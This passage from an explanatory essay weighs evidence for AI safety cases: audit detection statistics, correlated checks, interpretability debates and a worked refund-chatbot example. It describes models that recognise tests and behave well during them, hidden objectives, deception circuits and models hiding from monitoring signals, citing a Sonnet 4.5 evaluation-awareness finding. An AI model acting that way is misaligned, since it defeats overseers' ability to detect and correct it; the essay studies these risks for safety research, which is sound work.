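The detection rate is uncertain. An audit that finds eight of ten planted problems might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, at 95% confidence, so after a clean result the probability that the model has a problem could be anywhere from 0.3% to 5.8%. To show that an audit misses at most 1% of planted problems, a developer would need to plant about 300 and find every one, by the same 3/n rule that applies to tests without a failure. Repeating the audit on the same ten problems wouldn't substitute for testing it on more of them.

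Repeating an audit also helps less than adding a different kind of audit, because the second run tends to miss the same behaviour as the first. With ordinary chat, the AuditBench agent found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. If the runs for each behaviour are independent, two runs would miss the first behaviour about 0.4% of the time and the second 54%, for an average of 27%. The average would be 16% if each run found both behaviours at the combined rate of 60%. Replacing one of the two runs with one that used the summaries from Petri would lower the average from 27% to about 15%, because Petri was better at finding the second behaviour.

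The least certain assumption is that real problems are as easy to find as planted ones. If an audit finds 80% of planted problems but only 20% of real ones, a clean result reduces the probability that the model has a problem from 10% to 8.2%, not to 2.2%. A developer could narrow this gap by planting problems during the original training of a test copy, as Szablewski and colleagues did with small models, and by planting them in several different ways. For a large model this would be expensive, and the planted problems would still be ones that somebody had thought of.

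## Deciding whether partial evidence is enough

Developers have to decide whether to release a model while they still have doubts about it. They might have 30,000 tests with no failures, a filter that provably blocks one string, and an audit that found no problems. Each supports a different conclusion, and someone has to judge whether together they are enough evidence for the job the model will do.

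### Joining evidence in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. The author splits a broad claim into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. The shop could argue in this way that wrong refunds to ordinary customers will cost it at most £200 a day on average:

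| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model states a wrong refund at most once in 10,000 ordinary questions | 30,000 clean tests on randomly drawn questions |
| It answers at most 10,000 questions a day | A limit in the shop's software |
| No refund exceeds £200 unless a person approves it | A proof about a short program |
| Customers still ask the kinds of question the shop tested | A weekly comparison of new questions with old ones |

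The average daily cost is then at most 10,000 × 1/10,000 × £200 = £200. The shop needs both the tests, which limit how often the model makes a mistake, and the proof, which limits the cost of each mistake. The argument doesn't cover attackers, who could repeat one failing question 10,000 times and take £2 million in a day, so the shop should also limit its total daily refunds.

The argument linking the evidence to the claims needs as much care as the evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published sketch of a safety case in which no argument connects the evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. If a model fails a set of hacking tasks, someone still has to argue that the tasks cover the skills an attack would need and that the model was trying to succeed.

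### Several imperfect checks

A safety case for a model usually relies on several checks, each of which misses some problems. If two checks each miss 10% of problems and fail independently, they both miss only 1%. If they always miss the same problems, they both miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. In general, if each check misses a share m, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

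m² + r · m(1 − m).

With m = 0.1 and r = 0.5, this is 5.5%.

The cause of the correlation between checks' failures matters more than the number of checks. Suppose 1,000 models have a problem, and 50 of them recognise any test and behave well during it. Every behavioural check will miss those 50. If each check also misses 50 of the other 950, independently of the other checks, then one check misses 100 models, two together miss about 53, and three miss about 50. Adding more behavioural checks cannot bring the total below 50.

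Suppose instead that the third check examines activations. It misses 40% of problems, but its misses don't depend on whether the model recognises a test. The three checks together then miss about 21 models instead of 50, even though the third check alone misses four times as many problems as a behavioural one. This is Neel Nanda's main argument for interpretability in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), which describes interpretability as a source of "de-correlated signal" that can strengthen other safeguards.

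Developers have to measure how correlated the checks' misses are, because a check that looks inside the model may still share a weakness with one that doesn't. For example, a tool made from a copy of the suspect model may have learned to conceal the same things. Auditors could run both checks on the same planted problems and count how many both miss, but they would need a lot of problems. If each check misses 10%, 20 problems would rarely show whether the joint miss rate is 1% or 5%, because auditors would expect only 0.2 joint misses at the lower rate and 1 at the higher. With 300 problems, they would expect 3 and 15.

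Extra checks also raise more false alarms. If two independent checks each flag 5% of sound models, a developer who investigates every alarm will investigate almost 10% of sound models.

### Reporting how much was examined

A search that finds no problem is useful in a safety case only if readers know where the researchers looked. Barez and colleagues recommend limiting the conclusion to the parts searched and stating what fraction of the behaviours, features or computation the researchers examined, which tools they used and what those tools can miss. For example, a report might say that "no deception circuit was found" among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores, which estimate how much each part contributes to an output. If the researchers studied a proxy model, they can say only that they found no such circuit in the proxy.

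Barez and colleagues also imagine a team that checks the 1,000 SAE features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none contributes to deception, and declares the model safer. An unchecked feature with a harmless-sounding label could still contribute to deception, so the team should report how it chose the features as well as how many it checked.

It is hard to judge what share of a model's features researchers have found, because nobody knows the total. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Those figures would put the share found at about 3% at most, though the billion is a guess.

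Even an accurate percentage gives less reassurance than it may seem to. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a deception circuit, that the circuit is equally likely to be in any part, and that the researchers would recognise it if they examined that part. The formula for a clean audit then gives:

| Share of the model examined | Probability of a circuit after finding none |
|---|---|
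| 3% | 9.7% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

These figures are optimistic because researchers usually start with the parts most active on ordinary text. They are more likely to leave a circuit for a rare trigger until last.

Nanda asks whether someone who wants to prove that a model has no deception circuit would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of it. One reader of the essay suggested running only the 99.9% that researchers understand, so that nobody would have to search the rest. Someone replied that the understood part might still carry hidden information in the exact strengths of its features. Another reader doubted that any explanation so far accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered.

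### What to redo after an update

A safety case applies to a particular version of a model. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its safety practices fit new legal requirements. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company commits to reviewing the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if connecting the model to other software increases the risk.

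This rule would not be enough for claim A, because retraining can introduce a mistake about refunds without making the model any more capable. How much work an update creates depends on the kind of evidence:

| Evidence | What to do after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random tests | Run the full number again, preferably with new questions |
| Compact proof | Run the program on the new weights; the written argument still holds if the architecture is the same |
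| Circuit | Repeat the patching experiments, and look for a new circuit if they fail |
| Probes, SAEs and transcoders | Measure their errors on the new model, and retrain them if the errors have grown |
| Audit | Repeat it, and plant problems in a copy of the new model to measure how many it misses |
| Proof about an output filter | Nothing, unless the model has gained another way to send text |

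Interpretability tools need this attention because they can fail without warning. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering direction that stops working doesn't produce an error message, and a feature used as an alarm may stay off. They recommend tracking how such tools perform on live data. Removing a suspected circuit is also an update to the model. In one of their examples, the circuit for deceptive behaviour is reported to be gone, but a backup pathway has emerged after the removal.

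Withdrawing a model doesn't always undo what it has done. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional robotics company that uses an AI system to write code for its robots. If the company discovers a problem and switches the system off, some of the code it wrote may already be in robots that customers are using.

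### How other industries accept untested cases

No aircraft maker tests every combination of weather, wear and pilot error. Feakins and colleagues explain that aircraft count as safe because engineers made decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, not just because test aircraft don't crash. Tests, such as checking what a bird strike does to a propeller, are one part of the argument that an aircraft is safe.

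Nuclear operators also accept some risk, because a working plant always has some chance of a radioactive leak. British safety regulation requires them to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Medicine relies more heavily on samples. Regulators can approve a drug based on clinical trials even if nobody fully understands how it works. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, then by the same 3/n rule its rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, so doctors continue to report side effects after approval.

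Claim A is much like a drug trial, and claim B with a filter is like a well-designed safety device. Such comparisons fit claim C less well. A drug can't recognise that it is in a trial and suppress its side effects, as a model might. Engineers know why each part of an aircraft is there, but nobody chose the individual weights of a language model. A second copy of a model is also a poorer backup than an aircraft system with a different design, because it has the same flaws as the first.

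The possible harm may also have no clear limit. Risk assessments normally combine the probability of an event with its severity. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem to be infinite. They propose the British rule to avoid this problem. But applying the rule requires estimating how much each precaution reduces the risk, and nobody can do that reliably for hidden objectives.

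Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that safety cases for AI mostly concern finished models. They want developers to start the safety case before training and continue it until they retire the model. This could help with claim C. If developers could show that their training gave a model little reason to deceive them, they could assign a lower probability to a hidden objective before an audit, and a clean result would be more convincing. How much current training encourages deception is an open question.

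### How much understanding to aim for

Researchers disagree about how much interpretability can contribute to such a case. Amodei set one of the more ambitious targets, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within five to ten years it would dependably diagnose problems in even very advanced models, much like an MRI scan. His main argument is that behaviour is poor evidence about deception, because a deceptive model would not admit its aims if asked. The 2027 target still looks difficult, because tools that examine a model's internals have often done no better than varied prompts at finding deliberately planted problems.

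Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks this belief depends on judging behavioural tests by a stricter standard than interpretability, which has serious problems of its own, such as superposition and the errors in its best tools. He expects neither approach to be highly reliable against AI much more capable than people, and suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. But he is not very confident in this forecast, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might find better methods. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, summarises him as saying that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

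Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). It now works on problems where it can measure success, and it tries the simplest methods first.

Its main example is Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. Subtracting that direction raised the rate to roughly 8%, and SAE features worked no better. The researchers understood little of the model, but they still discovered that a reassuring result was wrong. The 8% is not the true rate, because the subtraction only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests and may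 have had side effects.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI argues that the field should aim for full understanding. He compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing one value at a time. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which shows the program's whole state, may discover several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also thinks developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working on a new kind of model. As evidence of progress, he compares the GPT-2 circuit of 26 attention heads with his team's sparse models, which do tasks of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. But he acknowledges that full understanding may be impossible, and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures his team can devise.

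One reader objected that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure in it makes the answer wrong. This is a serious problem for claim C, but less so for claims where something outside the model limits what the hidden structure can do, as a filter does for claim B. Another reader defended Gao's goal, arguing that developers who rely on a few internal signals may encourage models to hide from those signals, whereas a fuller understanding would be harder to evade.

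Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that the programme can succeed. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare a language model to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and they think a person probably couldn't grasp an accurate summary. A short summary would leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also cite a 2023 study of DeepMind's Chinchilla, in which researchers spent months finding a group of parts involved in one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

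Their point about rare cases is a good one, since the refund circuit that was 95% faithful failed on every question about foreign currency. But a verifier doesn't always need a summary of the whole model. The compact proof for the network that finds the largest number used a short explanation to guide a computer through the details. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns across many neurons instead of individual circuits. The Sonnet 4.5 result supports this, since it relied on a single such pattern.

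*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to the charge that the field has achieved little. For example, it says that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model. This is evidence that studying a model's internals can be useful, but not that it can show that a model is safe.

Part of the debate in 2026 has been about how to measure success. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports Google DeepMind's new approach but warns that the more researchers optimise for a measurable task, the less it may reflect their real goal. Google DeepMind had raised the same concern, with the example of a lie detector that gets a perfect score by catching only models that openly admit to lying. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who are rewarded for changing a model's behaviour will stop trying to understand it. It criticises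 natural language autoencoders because they can describe thoughts the model never had, and because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description. Anthropic's auditors used such descriptions successfully but confirmed them with other evidence, as a safety case should.

### What safety cases ask of interpretability

The safety-case proposals published in 2026 require less than the debate might suggest. Feakins and colleagues accept a qualitative understanding of a model's internals as one kind of evidence about risk, and they doubt that formal proof can work for general-purpose networks.

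Barrett and colleagues ask instead whether the people who approve a model understand the decision. They worry that developers work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write safety documents, so a convincing document no longer shows that anyone understands its argument. They propose that the decision-maker explain the system and the safety argument, predict what would happen in new situations, respond to challenges and list anything they don't understand. They tried the method on two scenarios but haven't yet tested whether its questions reveal how much a real decision-maker understands.

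They also require an argument that each simplification in the safety case is "true enough" for the decision. The same standard makes sense for interpretability. For example, "the model excludes the repeated name" is true enough to explain why GPT-2 small ranks Mary above John in the standard prompts, but not to predict every answer when both names appear twice.

A safety case can also avoid the question of whether a model has a hidden goal by arguing that the model couldn't act on one without being caught. Google DeepMind has published a case that a model lacks the abilities needed to scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports new concerns that materially affect the case's scope and how far it can support a decision. Even a sound case of this kind would no longer hold once the model gained those abilities, so developers would have to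 keep testing for them.

### Verdicts on the three claims

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence obtainable now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** at most one wrong refund in 10,000 ordinary questions | About 30,000 independent tests without a failure, on questions like those customers send | All of it | Can be established at 95% confidence for one version of the model, while customers' questions stay similar |
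| **B, model alone:** no input of up to 1,000 tokens makes it output the secret | A proof that covers every such input | Failed attacks, and proofs for much smaller networks | Not established; one successful attack would refute it |
| **B, model with a filter** | A proof that every output passes through a correct filter | All of it | Can be proved for the exact string, but not for hints or encoded versions |
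| **C:** the model pursues no hidden objective | A definition of a hidden objective, and an argument that rules one out in the whole network | Audits that find some planted problems | Not established; a clean audit makes a hidden objective somewhat less likely |

None of the positive verdicts requires checking every possibility or explaining the network. For claim A, interpretability could still help the shop find types of questions its tests should include. Interpretability matters most for claim C, but its evidence is also weakest there.

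A developer can use a model without establishing claim C if other controls limit the damage. Suppose the shop refunds at most £1,000 a day, staff would notice any abuse within three days, and the model has no other way to cause harm. A hidden objective could then cost the shop at most £3,000. Even if there were a 10% chance that the model had one, the expected loss would be at most £300, which the shop might reasonably accept. A 10% chance would be far too high for a model that controls a power grid.
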